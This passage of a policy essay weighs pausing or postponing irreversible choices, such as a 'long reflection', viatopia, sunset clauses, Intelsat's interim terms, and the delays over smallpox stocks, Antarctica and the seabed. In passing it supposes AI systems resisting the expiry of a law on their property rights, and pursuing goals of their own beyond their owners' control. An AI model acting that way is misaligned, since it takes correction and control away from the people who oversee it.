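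Some group would have a strong reason to settle the galaxy before the long reflection ends. Stocker points out that the first group to do so might gain far more than it would by waiting, and that people who waited would be giving up benefits for descendants more distant from them in time than the builders of the pyramids. If the reflection lasted 10,000 years, some 500 generations would have to do this. Much longer lives would help, since people might live to see the reflection end, but whether to extend human life that far is one of the questions the reflection is meant to consider.

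Stocker also argues that if everyone knows a group could benefit from breaking the pause, everyone will expect the pause to fail, and it will then have no chance of lasting. This holds only if breaking the pause would in fact be beneficial. A group that is sure to receive a good share of the stars by waiting has less to gain by seizing them, so an early agreement on shares, like the one Moorhouse proposes, could make the pause more stable. But the agreement would have to last as long as the pause, and Moorhouse had trouble explaining how two great powers could be held to one at all.

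A very quick reflection would avoid most of these difficulties. Stocker considers the possibility that the answers need only computing power, in which case a large enough machine might find them in days. But people could start a war or create a tyranny while building it, so he thinks the building period would need the same protection that the reflection was supposed to provide.

Another criticism is that a successful pause could make people worse at thinking. In war, trade and engineering, some false beliefs lead to failures, such as the collapse of a badly designed bridge. Without such failures to correct people, ideas may spread because they are enjoyable or help people show loyalty to a group. If the economy also stopped growing, people could get richer only at each other's expense, and they would have more reason to use moral arguments as propaganda.

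MacAskill's free migration would provide one remaining test of a society's ideas, because people could leave if those ideas worked badly. But he has also suggested that international rules might have to stop any country from growing populous enough to dominate the rest. A country that reached this limit by attracting people would have to turn others away, so migration would stop providing evidence about the countries for which that evidence had been clearest.

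The criticism applies mainly to a world without growth or competition, which Ord isn't proposing. In his version, engineers would still build bridges and firms could still go bankrupt. Competition is also an unreliable guide to ethics, since slave plantations could be very profitable. The worry is more serious for the questions the reflection is meant to answer, because a wrong conclusion about the value of future lives doesn't produce a visible failure like a collapsed bridge. That problem would exist with or without a pause.

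### The lock-in paradox

Keeping humanity's options open for thousands of years requires closing some of them. For example, a ban on settling other stars would have to bind people who think it is wrong and withstand their attempts to overturn it. An institution strong enough to enforce the ban might itself be an example of lock-in.

Starting the long reflection may require settling some of the questions it is meant to postpone. Stocker argues, for example, that ending the risk of nuclear war could require a world government or a single country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) contains the same tension. His conditions for reaching a good future include both keeping a wide variety of futures possible and making the structures that do so stable enough that they "cannot be easily overturned".

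An institution can restrict some choices and still reduce lock-in, because lock-in depends on how many long-run outcomes remain likely. A ban on early settlement removes one set of outcomes, but without it the first group to launch might remove many more. The institution can be worth having if more outcomes stay open with it than without it, and if people can end it when they no longer need it.

The rule for ending it therefore matters a great deal. If a bare majority can end the reflection, it will probably end too early, while if everyone has to agree, a single group can prolong it forever, as Hanson fears. Suppose the world consists of ten blocs that vote once a century. While there is still a lot to learn, each bloc has a 30% chance of voting to stop. Once reflection has done its work, each has an 80% chance. The results depend on how many votes it takes to stop:

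| Votes needed to stop | Chance of stopping too early within 10,000 years | Average number of votes before it stops, once it should | The same, if one bloc always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 99% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 8 of 10 | 15% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 9 of 10 | 1.4% | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.06% | 9.3 | Never |

With a threshold of eight or nine votes, the world could avoid ending the reflection too early or continuing it forever. But this result depends on the blocs deciding independently and on their values not adapting to the world they live in. Hanson expects people to get used to a static society and come to see it as ideal. If this reduced each bloc's chance of voting to stop from 80% to 50%, the nine-vote rule would take 93 votes on average to end the reflection, more than 9,000 years longer than necessary.

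Voting rules don't help if the enforcers ignore the vote, and an organisation that can stop every unauthorised launch on Earth for 10,000 years can probably also stop its own abolition. The safest way to reduce this danger is to give the organisation less to enforce or less time to enforce it, and recent proposals try to do one or the other.

### Aiming for a good position

MacAskill now prefers a broader goal, which he calls *viatopia*. He compares society to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do in life but knows that a good education will help. Society could likewise aim for peace, wealth, scientific knowledge and a low risk of catastrophe without first agreeing on what they are for. The long reflection is one possible viatopia. Another might be the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities try out different ways of life, anyone can leave, and no community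 can impose its vision on the others.

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) defines viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society with a 50% chance of the best feasible outcome and a 50% chance of a future worth nothing would just qualify. For people who don't think value can be measured in this way, he offers a stricter version that requires a very high chance of a nearly ideal outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one.

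The concept avoids some objections to the long reflection because it doesn't require a fixed period of waiting. It need not involve sacrifices by 500 generations, and a society could qualify while its economy grew and its companies competed. MacAskill still wants better arguments to win out over time, and Dai thinks this is the difficult part. Dai replied that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that the vast majority seem to have neither the mental capacity nor a good enough philosophical tradition to reflect well. He thinks they would need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one so convincing that everyone accepted it.

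David Mathers, another reader, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill could answer that people can more easily agree that peace and knowledge are useful than agree on the ideal society. That answer works for his general list, but not for harder choices. For example, he says that people without a larger goal can't decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom. His list doesn't settle that choice either, because it contains both material abundance and a very low risk of catastrophe. He calls the list provisional and has promised more detail.

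Viatopia also needs people who are willing to aim for it. *Viatopia and Buy-In* argues that most people are content once they have enough, so the abundance that advanced AI could bring would make them easy to satisfy during the reflection. This may be true of most people, but a pause fails if even a few ambitious people break it, and they are the least likely to feel they have enough.

### Starting with a month

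Nobody today could get the world to agree to a 10,000-year pause. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests starting with steps that last only a month. The country that leads in AI could pause its most advanced development for a month, which it might be able to do alone without losing its lead. Its leaders could then decide they needed another month, and then several more. Or, once somebody has built AI that is safe and as capable as a human, the leading country could invite every other country to a one-month convention on how to govern the world afterwards. If a month wasn't enough, the delegates could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and meet again.

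MacAskill sees this as a benign form of lock-in escape velocity. Each short period of reflection would help people see that they needed a longer one, and they would choose its length with better information than anyone has now. The process is more likely to last if the periods get longer. If people extend a pause by one month at a time, with a 99% chance of agreeing each time, the pause has about a 30% chance of lasting ten years. If each period is twice as long as the one before, they need to agree only six times, and the chance rises to 94%.

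A ruler who entrenches himself for ten years will want to stay in power for the next twenty, and he will have more power to do so. By contrast, a reader, Jacob Watts, noted that people who pause may want something different by the end of the month. They may find that they were right to stop, or grow impatient as their rivals catch up. Watts also pointed out that a series of temporary constitutions, each lasting longer than the one before, could turn into an ordinary lock-in without anyone choosing it.

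MacAskill says he hopes the pause may become much longer than a month, and this openness could also count against the plan. Another reader, OscarD, expected opponents to see a one-month pause as the start of a slippery slope, though he didn't think supporters should hide their hope for a longer one. Starting small makes the reflection more feasible and reduces the power needed to enforce it at first, but the enforcement problem returns if the pause succeeds and the periods grow to centuries.

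### Separating deliberation from competition

Like Assadi, the AI researcher Paul Christiano worries that competition may change what people want before they have decided what they want. He agrees that two rivals, whom he calls Alice and Bob, could try to prevent this by pausing their competition while they think. But they would have to stop economic development as well as war, since either could give one of them an advantage later. He thinks this is too ambitious to rely on.

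He suggests that Alice and Bob each leave the competing to AI systems that share their aims. These systems would earn money for them, fight for them if necessary, and keep them safe. Meanwhile, Alice and Bob would live fairly ordinary lives and change at a pace they were comfortable with. Once they had decided what they wanted, each would tell their AI systems how to use the resources those systems had gained.

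This removes much of the difficulty that Hanson and Stocker describe. Nobody has to freeze technology or prevent ordinary change, and a group can get ahead without breaking an agreement. People could also take as long as they liked to think without falling behind. The lock-in paradox becomes less severe because no authority has to enforce a worldwide pause.

The plan depends on AI that reliably does what its owners intend, which nobody yet knows how to build at that level of capability. If the AI systems pursued goals of their own, people who delegated to them would lose control and gain no time. The plan therefore can't replace Ord's version of the reflection, which is meant to take place before superintelligence exists.

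Even with reliable AI, Christiano doesn't expect deliberation to be cleanly separated from competition. Alice and Bob need to talk to learn from each other, but each can use the conversation to manipulate the other. They could think in isolation for a while, but then neither would know whether the other had become hostile. And if launching early secures distant galaxies for good, their AI systems might have to send out ships before anyone has decided what the ships should do.

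Christiano also concedes that competition normally takes influence away from communities with badly mistaken beliefs, whereas under his plan such a community could keep its share of the universe and waste it. He and Dai differ greatly on how much this matters. When Dai asked how much of the future's potential value people would lose by failing to deliberate well, Christiano guessed about 10% from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid and another 10% from harder ones. Dai put the total above 50%. These guesses explain why Christiano is fairly comfortable letting people think in safety and Dai is not.

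If Bob's AI systems win the competition against Alice's, she may also finish her reflection with nothing left to apply it to. Both would have preferred an early promise to respect each other's interests, but they may still be discussing it at human speed when it becomes clear who has won. Their best chance is probably to agree quickly on a minimum share for the loser and leave almost everything else for later.

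## Commitments with an end date

People who need to act soon but don't trust their own judgment can make a decision that ends on a set date. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should work this way. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (September 1789), he asked whether one generation has the right to bind the next, and concluded that it doesn't. In his view the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may live off it but can't leave their successors with obligations.

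Jefferson then worked out how long a law could last. If everyone in a generation came of age on the same day and died on the same day, their laws could last as long as they did. Real generations overlap, so he asked how long it takes for half of the adults alive at one time to die. Using a mortality table by the naturalist Buffon that covered 23,994 deaths, he calculated 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He wrote that enforcing a law for longer would be "an act of force, and not of right".

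Jefferson was especially concerned about debt. If the French under Louis XV had borrowed money from Genoa, paid no interest for 19 years, and promised 12⅝% of the loan every year after that, the lenders would have lost nothing, because this is roughly 5% interest on a debt that has grown by 5% a year for 19 years. Most of the people who spent the money would never have paid for it. Jefferson wanted France's new constitution to void any part of a public debt still unpaid after 19 years. He expected this to discourage wars as well.

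If only 55% of adults supported a law, deaths and newcomers could turn the majority against it within a few years, well before Jefferson's 19-year term ended. The term also grows as people live longer. If life expectancy rose to 1,400 years, as Bostrom imagines after a successful launch of superintelligence, half the adults would take about 970 years to die, and Jefferson's rule would let a law last that long.

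### Madison's reply

Jefferson argued that laws need an expiry date even though later generations can repeal them, because factions, bribery and unequal representation get in the way of the majority and make repeal much harder than it sounds. Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, in February 1790, that the same obstacles would get in the way of renewing good laws.

A simple example shows that both men were right. Suppose two chambers and a president must all agree to pass, renew or repeal a law, and each decides independently. Each has a 70% chance of wanting to end a bad law and a 20% chance of wanting to end a good one.

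| | Law lasts until repealed | Law lapses unless renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a bad law survives | 66% | 3% |
| Chance that a good law survives | 99% | 51% |

If half of all laws are bad, expiry gives the right result 74% of the time, compared with 67% for repeal. If only a quarter are bad, repeal is better, giving the right result 83% of the time, compared with 63% for expiry. End dates therefore make the most sense for unfamiliar questions, which legislators are likely to get wrong, and the least sense for laws that have worked for generations.

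Madison also thought a constitution that lapsed every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age. Each revision would create factions that might not otherwise exist, and if people failed to agree in time, they would have no government. Debts were a problem too, because a war to prevent a conquest benefits many later generations, who can fairly help pay for it. Most property rights depend on ordinary laws, so property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and its owners would have less reason to work on it.

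Madison preferred to assume that people consent to existing laws unless they object. This is hard to reconcile with Jefferson's point that people may object for years without being able to repeal anything. But Madison didn't reject Jefferson's idea entirely. He thought it could usefully discourage a generation from burdening its successors, and said he would be pleased if Congress announced it as a principle, though he had little hope of that.

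### Ways of keeping a decision open

Legislators have since used narrower versions of Jefferson's idea. The most direct is a *sunset clause*, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. When Congress expanded police and intelligence powers in the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, it gave 16 provisions an end date. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it extended the other two several times before letting them lapse in 2020. Britain's income tax still formally expires every year, and Parliament always renews it.

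Legislators ought to renew good laws, so a high renewal rate doesn't prove that sunset clauses are useless. The better test is whether legislators would pass the law if it didn't already exist, but that is hard to find out. Still, a sunset clause doesn't guarantee that anyone will reconsider the law.

An interim constitution applies the same idea to a whole system of government. South Africa adopted one in 1993 so that it could hold its first election open to all races before settling its permanent constitution. The negotiators agreed on 34 principles that the permanent version had to respect, so the white minority could accept an election it was sure to lose without leaving everything to the winners. The Constitutional Court rejected the first draft in 1996 for failing to meet all the principles, and approved a revised one later that year. The legal scholar Ozan Varol calls such documents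 temporary constitutions.

Constitution-makers can also leave a question to later legislators, which the legal scholars Rosalind Dixon and Tom Ginsburg call "deciding not to decide". The American constitution, for example, created a Supreme Court but left Congress to decide whether to have any lower federal courts. Postponing the decision avoids a dispute that might prevent any agreement, but it lets whoever wins the next elections decide. A milder version is to allow for a later review, as the Antarctic Treaty did by letting parties request one after 30 years.

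Drafters who want a rule to last without being permanent can make it slow to change. In Sweden, parliament can amend the constitution only by passing the same text twice, with a general election in between. A majority must therefore keep its support through an election to change the rules, so a few months of anger isn't enough. Requiring a very large majority instead may let a small group block a change that most people have wanted for decades.

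Even constitutions without an expiry date tend not to last. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national constitutions since 1789 have lasted less than 20 years on average, close to the term Jefferson proposed. Many ended in coups or revolutions, though, and a scheduled vote would have been a much safer way to reconsider them.

### How Intelsat began with temporary terms

An end date can also help get an agreement signed. The main example is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the American government wanted a quick victory in the space race and worried that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private network that ignored poor countries. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company under government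 supervision, to set up a worldwide system with other countries.

COMSAT first planned to own the whole system and lease channels to foreign users. The Europeans refused (Hadar, 1991, *Coordination of a Separate Communications Satellite System Under the INTELSAT Agreements*), but they didn't have the technology to build a rival, so they accepted American leadership. They insisted that the arrangements be temporary because they expected American dominance to pass and didn't want a permanent institution to preserve it.

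Under the interim agreements of August 1964, COMSAT, the American member, managed the system and held about 60% of the votes. New members could reduce this share, but never below 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, COMSAT needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5% of the votes, so it needed at least some Europeans.

The treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), also set a timetable for replacing these terms. A committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969. The United States then had to hold a conference within three months, and the members would aim to have the new terms in force by January 1970. The new terms had to protect everyone's investment, be open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union, and give every party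 a say in general policy. The interim terms would continue until the new ones took effect.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The negotiations took longer than planned, and the new terms came into force only in February 1973. By then Intelsat had grown from 11 members to 83. French and German companies were also developing their own satellites, which strengthened the Europeans' position. The final agreement capped the American vote at 40%, gradually moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself, and allowed members to set up regional networks under certain conditions.

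The temporary terms worked because each side got what it cared about most. The United States wanted speed and control over the early decisions, above all the choice of geostationary satellites, which stay over one point on the equator and need only simple ground stations. It was willing to give up influence later. The Europeans initially had little influence, but they got a promise to renegotiate when they expected to be stronger.

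However, the end date didn't undo what the Americans had done with their early control. The network stayed geostationary, and Hadar notes that the interim rules had guaranteed COMSAT and the United States almost all the contracts for satellites and related equipment. A temporary agreement can have permanent effects, so parties who accept one should look closely at which decisions will be made in its first few years.

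The same bargain may also be harder to strike over AI. Forethought points out that the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control if it expects its lead to grow. Its allies would also have less reason to want the trade, because a country that expects to be weaker in ten years should prefer permanent terms today to a promise of new talks.

### End dates for laws made after AGI

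In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a period such as 20 years unless people reauthorize them. He worries that AGI could make it possible to enforce a commitment forever. He thinks end dates are most important for decisions that nobody yet has the wisdom to make well, such as those about the rights of AI systems and the use of resources in space. He would also consider them for the governance of projects to build AGI.

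He suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years. If AI systems do most of the world's thinking, far more may change in five years than used to change in fifty. Suppose a law lasts until the world has used 20 times as much computation as it uses in the law's first year. If annual use never grows, the law lasts 20 years. If it doubles every year, the law expires during the fifth year, because total use is 15 times the first year's after four years and 31 times after five.

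Measuring time this way has two drawbacks. A company or country with enough computers could bring the expiry date forward by running them harder, or put it off by leaving them idle. And faster computers don't make people deliberate faster, so a parliament might have only weeks to replace a law it had expected to last for years. Both problems would be smaller if computation triggered only a review, and people then had a fixed number of months to decide.

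End dates suit some of MacAskill's examples better than others. If a law lets companies claim asteroids for 20 years, its expiry won't bring back what they have already mined. Leasing asteroids to companies would keep more options open than letting them own asteroids. AI rights raise Madison's objection about property. If AI systems could own things only until a certain date, they and everyone who traded with them would struggle to plan, and the systems might have reason to resist the law's expiry. Legislators could avoid some of this by letting only the rules for new property lapse. Temporarily denying AI systems rights isn't necessarily safer, because if they can suffer, nobody can later undo that suffering.

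Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the Intelsat model in a draft treaty under which the United States and a group of allies would build AGI together. The terms would be interim, and the members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether they had developed AGI.

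The timing is a weak point in this draft. The members would set the permanent terms up to five years after AGI arrived, when an intelligence explosion might already have made one of them dominant. The draft also has no rule for what happens if they miss the deadline. Changing the treaty would take two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, with at least 52%, could block any change. If the deadline were earlier, such as a fixed number of years after the treaty is signed, the members would be more likely to negotiate while they still need each other.

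### When temporary rules become permanent

A sunset clause may delay permanence without preventing it. If legislators have a 90% chance of renewing a 20-year law each time it comes up, it will last 200 years on average. Officials who enforce the law and companies that profit from it will argue for renewal, while people who would have been better off without it may not realize this. A government with temporary emergency powers can also use them to weaken the opponents who would vote against renewing them, which could move it towards lock-in escape velocity.

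One remedy is to make each renewal harder than the last, for example by requiring a larger majority. If the chance of renewal fell from 90% the first time to 80%, 70% and then 60%, the law would have a 30% chance of surviving all four renewals, compared with 66% if the chance stayed at 90%. This suits emergency powers, which should become less necessary with time, but it would be a poor rule for a treaty that keeps the peace.

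Legislators may also renew a bad law because they fear having no law at all. West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 was meant to serve only until the country was reunited, but in 1990 the Germans kept it, partly because it had worked well and partly because they thought they had no time to replace it. Drafters can reduce this pressure by naming a fallback in advance, such as a return to the earlier rules. A law can then expire without causing the chaos that Madison feared.

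Intelsat's fallback was to keep the interim terms until the members agreed on new ones. This kept the satellites running, but it gave members who preferred the interim terms a reason to delay. Forethought reports that the American negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible, and it lasted three years longer than planned. The members could have discouraged delay by agreeing that the American share of the votes would fall by five percentage points for each year the new terms were late.

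Drafters also need to say how one set of rules will replace another. According to COMSAT's *Accession, Supersession and Buy-Out Under the Definitive Arrangements* (1969), a draft prepared for the American delegation, the interim agreements did not specify when the new terms would count as in force, what would happen to members who didn't want to continue, or how rights would pass from the old members to the new ones. The delegates had to settle these questions during the negotiations, when each country could already see which answers would suit it.

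### The race before expiry

If the parties will divide something again on a known date, each has reason to be as strong as possible by then. Suppose two countries will renegotiate the division of resources worth 100, and each will receive a share equal to its share of their combined spending on military and economic strength. If one spends x and the other y, the first gains:

100 × x / (x + y) − x

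Each country does best to keep spending until one more unit spent brings in only one more unit of resources. When both do this, each spends 25. They still divide the resources equally, so their spending has wasted half of the total value.

The countries can reduce the waste by renegotiating less. If 80 of the 100 units stay divided equally and only the other 20 are reopened, each country will spend 5 instead of 25. The European satellite programmes show that preparing for a renegotiation isn't always wasteful, since the satellites were useful in themselves. Preparing by building weapons or rushing AI development would be far worse.

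A known end date can also undermine an agreement long before it expires. Suppose each year of cooperation is worth 1 to each country, and a country that cheats gains 3 at once but ends the agreement. With two years left, a country gains 3 by cheating and only 2 by cooperating. Its rival knows this and has reason to cheat first, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the start. This is a particular problem for the balanced growth that Moorhouse suggests, in which each country keeps to a deal because the other could retaliate later.

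The countries could avoid this by making the end date uncertain. If the agreement has a 10% chance of ending each year, they can always expect nine more years of cooperation, which is worth more than the 3 they would gain by cheating. But an uncertain date makes it harder for everyone else to plan. It may be better to end different parts of the agreement in different years, so that a country that cheats on one part always has something to lose on the others.

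### Protecting the weaker side

Forethought mentions expiry dates as a way to make a power-sharing deal between the United States and China more modest, and so perhaps easier to reach. But an end date can remove most of the benefit of signing early, because the deal may expire before either country needs its protection. In Moorhouse's example, the two countries have equal chances of becoming dominant and agree to take 5,000 units each. Suppose the deal expires when one of them has a 99% chance of winning a new race. If they again divide the surplus equally, the stronger country will get about 9,560 units and the weaker one about 440.

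The members of Intelsat partly avoided this by setting conditions that any later agreement had to meet. South Africa did the same with its 34 principles, and had a court to enforce them. Forethought's draft treaty relies more on physical safeguards. The project would encrypt its AI models and divide them among the founding members, so that using them would require the consent of two-thirds of those members. At least half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut them all down.

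These safeguards could stop a country from seizing the project overnight, but they would do less against one that had secretly built its own AI or found a way around the switches. They would also have to stay in place until the members had agreed on new terms. If they lapsed along with the interim treaty, the weaker members would lose them just as the negotiations became most important.

An end date suits rules that the parties expect to improve as they learn, but not terms that protect each party in case it becomes the weaker side. If the United States and China agreed early to guarantee each other a minimum share of resources, that guarantee should have no end date, while the rules on how to use the resources could lapse every 20 years.

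## How postponement has fared: smallpox stocks, Antarctica, the seabed and space

Whether a delay lasts depends a great deal on who can end it and what they would gain by doing so. Governments have postponed four large decisions for decades, with different results:

| Decision | Postponed since | Who could end the delay | Has it held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying the last smallpox virus | 1993 | The United States and Russia, which keep it | Yes, past every deadline |
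| Settling who owns Antarctica and whether to mine it | 1959 | No country alone, unless it leaves the treaties | Yes |
| Mining the deep seabed | 1969 | Any country with a willing company | So far |
| Claiming resources in space | 1967 | Any country that can reach them | Nobody has seriously tested it |

These cases may make postponement look easier than it is. Governments tend to put off decisions that nobody is in a hurry to make, and for most of this period nobody could have mined the seabed or an asteroid at a profit.

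### Smallpox: a delay that its supporters could enforce

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The last natural case occurred in 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still officially keep the virus. Destroying it looks like clearing the forest in Arrow and Fisher's model, because nobody could study the virus afterwards. But keeping the virus carries a risk that keeping a forest doesn't, since an escape could start an epidemic.

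WHO originally planned to destroy the smallpox stocks in 1993, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*, but the United States and other developed countries pressed for more time. According to Forbes' *Will Destruction Of Smallpox Virus Get Postponed Again?*, the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, decided in 1996 on a new date of 30 June 1999. The Assembly later moved the date to 2002, then dropped it that year.

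In 2006 the members of the World Health Assembly couldn't agree on a new date for destroying the smallpox stocks, CIDRAP (2006) reported. In 2011 the United States and Russia proposed waiting five more years before setting one. Iran led the countries that wanted the virus destroyed immediately, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Can Keep Smallpox* (2011), and the Assembly settled on three years. Three years later, it again set no date. The People's Health Movement, which campaigns for destruction, cites a 2024 WHO document in which the matter was still undecided.

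The reasons for waiting changed. In the early 1990s scientists wanted to read the virus's genetic code first, which they had done by 1994. After that, the main reasons were to develop new drugs, safer vaccines and better tests. Because nobody has smallpox any more, developers can't try a drug on patients, so they test it on live virus in the laboratory and on animals infected with related viruses.

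This work led to a smallpox drug, which American regulators approved in 2018, and a safer vaccine, which they approved in 2019. Doctors used the vaccine when mpox, a related disease, spread around the world in 2022. It is less clear how much of this work required live smallpox virus. In 2019 WHO's advisers saw no need to keep the virus to develop safer vaccines, beyond studies they had already approved.

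That finding didn't bring destruction much closer, because the two countries could point to other research. In 2011 the Assembly had repeated that they should destroy the virus after completing "crucial research", according to CIDRAP's *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction* (2011). Because there is always another drug to develop, a government that wanted to keep the virus could accept the principle of destroying it without ever having to do so.

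Nobody knows how risky it is to keep the stocks. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox, most likely after the virus escaped from a laboratory in her building. In 2011 Iran warned that the stocks could fall into the wrong hands. If the chance of an escape or theft were 0.1% a year, the total chance over the 33 years since 1993 would be about 3%.

However, destroying the stocks would now achieve less than it would have in 1993. In 2014 workers near Washington found forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s in a storeroom, and there may be others elsewhere. Scientists can also make viruses from scratch. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by post. If synthetic smallpox and the official stocks each carried a risk of 0.1% a year, destroying the stocks would only halve the total risk.

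Destroying the stocks would also be less of a loss now that scientists could probably use DNA synthesis to remake the virus if they ever had a good reason to. This makes the decision less important but doesn't settle it. Those who want to keep the stocks, known as "retentionists" according to KFF, can argue that the world needs better drugs in case somebody makes the virus. The "destructionists" can reply that nobody needs the vials to develop those drugs, and that governments can remove the risk of an accident with the official stocks by destroying them.

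The delay has lasted mainly because the countries that wanted it also had the virus. The Assembly can't force either of them to destroy its stock. If its members fail to agree, the virus stays where it is, so opponents of destruction only need to prevent an agreement. Either country could destroy its own stock without the other, but this would leave the other as the only official holder, which neither wants.

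### Antarctica: removing the reason to race

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped, and in 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 left the dispute over territorial claims unresolved. Under Article IV, no country gave up its claim or had to recognise anyone else's. No country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, so the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Frozen Continent and the Drowning Global South* says that Article IV "froze" the claims. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken its claim.

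This is probably the main reason the claimants accepted it. A country that ignores a rival's activities on land it claims can weaken its own case, so each claimant would have had to keep sending ships and building huts just to maintain its claim. Under the treaty it could stop without losing anything. The treaty also kept military bases, including Soviet and American ones, off land the claimants considered theirs, and it gave each of them a veto over later decisions. They gave up little, because claims that both superpowers ignored weren't worth much.

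Article IV therefore removed most of the reason for countries to rush to strengthen their claims before a later settlement, but they still want to have people in Antarctica in case the treaty ends. In 1977 Argentina flew a pregnant woman to one of its bases so that the first person born on the Antarctic mainland would be Argentine.

The Antarctic Treaty didn't cover mining. In 1988 its members completed a convention that would have allowed mining under strict rules, but it couldn't take effect without the countries that claim territory in Antarctica. Australia, joined by France, decided not to bring it into force, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*. Two ships had spilled oil in early 1989, one off the Antarctic coast and the other, the Exxon Valdez, in Alaska. According to the Ocean Foundation, the same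 governments were negotiating an environmental protocol a year after finishing the convention. They signed the protocol in Madrid in 1991, and it took effect in 1998.

Article 7 of the protocol bans all activity involving Antarctic minerals except scientific research. This suited the claimants for much the same reason as Article IV. If the convention had taken effect, foreign companies might have mined land that Australia considers its own, and Australia would have had to share control over them. The ban prevents such mining and leaves Australia's claim intact. Countries also gave up little by accepting the ban, because nobody had found a deposit worth mining under the ice.

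The Antarctic mining ban has no end date, as The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Antarctic Treaty Members Reaffirm Commitment to Mining Ban* (2016) explains. Many people mistakenly think it expires in 2048, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs calls it a fifty-year moratorium. Until 2048, every voting member has to agree to a change. After that, any voting member can call a review conference, where a majority that includes three-quarters of the 26 countries that had a vote in 1991 can adopt an amendment.

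After an amendment to lift the ban is adopted, all 26 of those countries must still ratify it, according to ASOC's *The Antarctic Treaty*, and binding rules for mining must be in force before the ban can end. If each country independently had a 90% chance of ratifying, the chance that all 26 did would be only 6%.

But a country that wants to mine could also leave the protocol. If an amendment hasn't taken effect three years after its adoption, any member may give notice and leave two years later. The earliest a country could leave this way is about 2053. The South African newspaper Daily Maverick (2024) traces this clause to the United States, whose government told Congress in 1992 that it had refused to sign an unbreakable ban.

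The clause helps explain why people describe the rules so differently. CSIS's *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica* emphasises that the members would first have to agree on mining rules by consensus. Daily Maverick (2024) calls the claim that only consensus can end the ban a "dangerous half-truth". Both have a point, because a majority can't lift the ban for everyone, but if it adopts an amendment that later stalls, individual countries can leave.

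The ban on mining in Antarctica has held so far. The treaty's members reaffirmed it in 2016 and again in a 2023 declaration, which also warned against the myth that the ban expires in 2048, according to Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting*. The exception for scientific research has caused the most trouble, since a survey that maps rock layers for geologists can also show where the oil is. Russia describes its surveys as science, but in May 2024, after reports that it had been searching for oil and gas, Chile's president Gabriel Boric said his country would firmly oppose any attempt to extract them.

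During the delay, scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer from a British station in Antarctica, and ice cores from the continent gave them a climate record that goes back 800,000 years. These findings don't help decide who owns Antarctica, but governments postponed that question to avoid a conflict, not to find the answer. A delay of that kind can succeed even if nobody learns anything that helps settle the question.

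### The seabed: how one country can force the date

Lumps of rock the size of potatoes lie across parts of the deep ocean floor, especially in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between Hawaii and Mexico. These nodules contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. They grow by only a few millimetres every million years, so mining permanently removes both the nodules and a surface that many deep-sea animals live on. Machine tracks from a mining test in 1979 were still visible more than forty years later.

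In *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969), the UN General Assembly declared that countries and companies were "bound to refrain" from exploiting the international seabed until there was an international regime for it. The vote was 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions. This was a weak basis for a moratorium, because such resolutions aren't binding in the way treaties are, and the opponents included the United States, which had companies that might want to mine.

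The UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970) followed a year later, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea turned its main ideas into a treaty in 1982. Under the convention, the seabed beyond national waters is the common heritage of humankind. The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, controls all mining there and must share the benefits fairly. According to Alberts and Alegría, in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, it has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001. But it hasn't finished the rules for commercial mining, which hasn't begun anywhere.

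The convention's members had tried to keep these talks from going on forever. Under a 1994 agreement, a country can tell the Authority that a company it sponsors intends to apply to mine. The Authority's council then has two years to finish the rules. If it misses the deadline, it must still consider the application and provisionally approve it under whatever rules exist, although members disagree on whether it could reject it.

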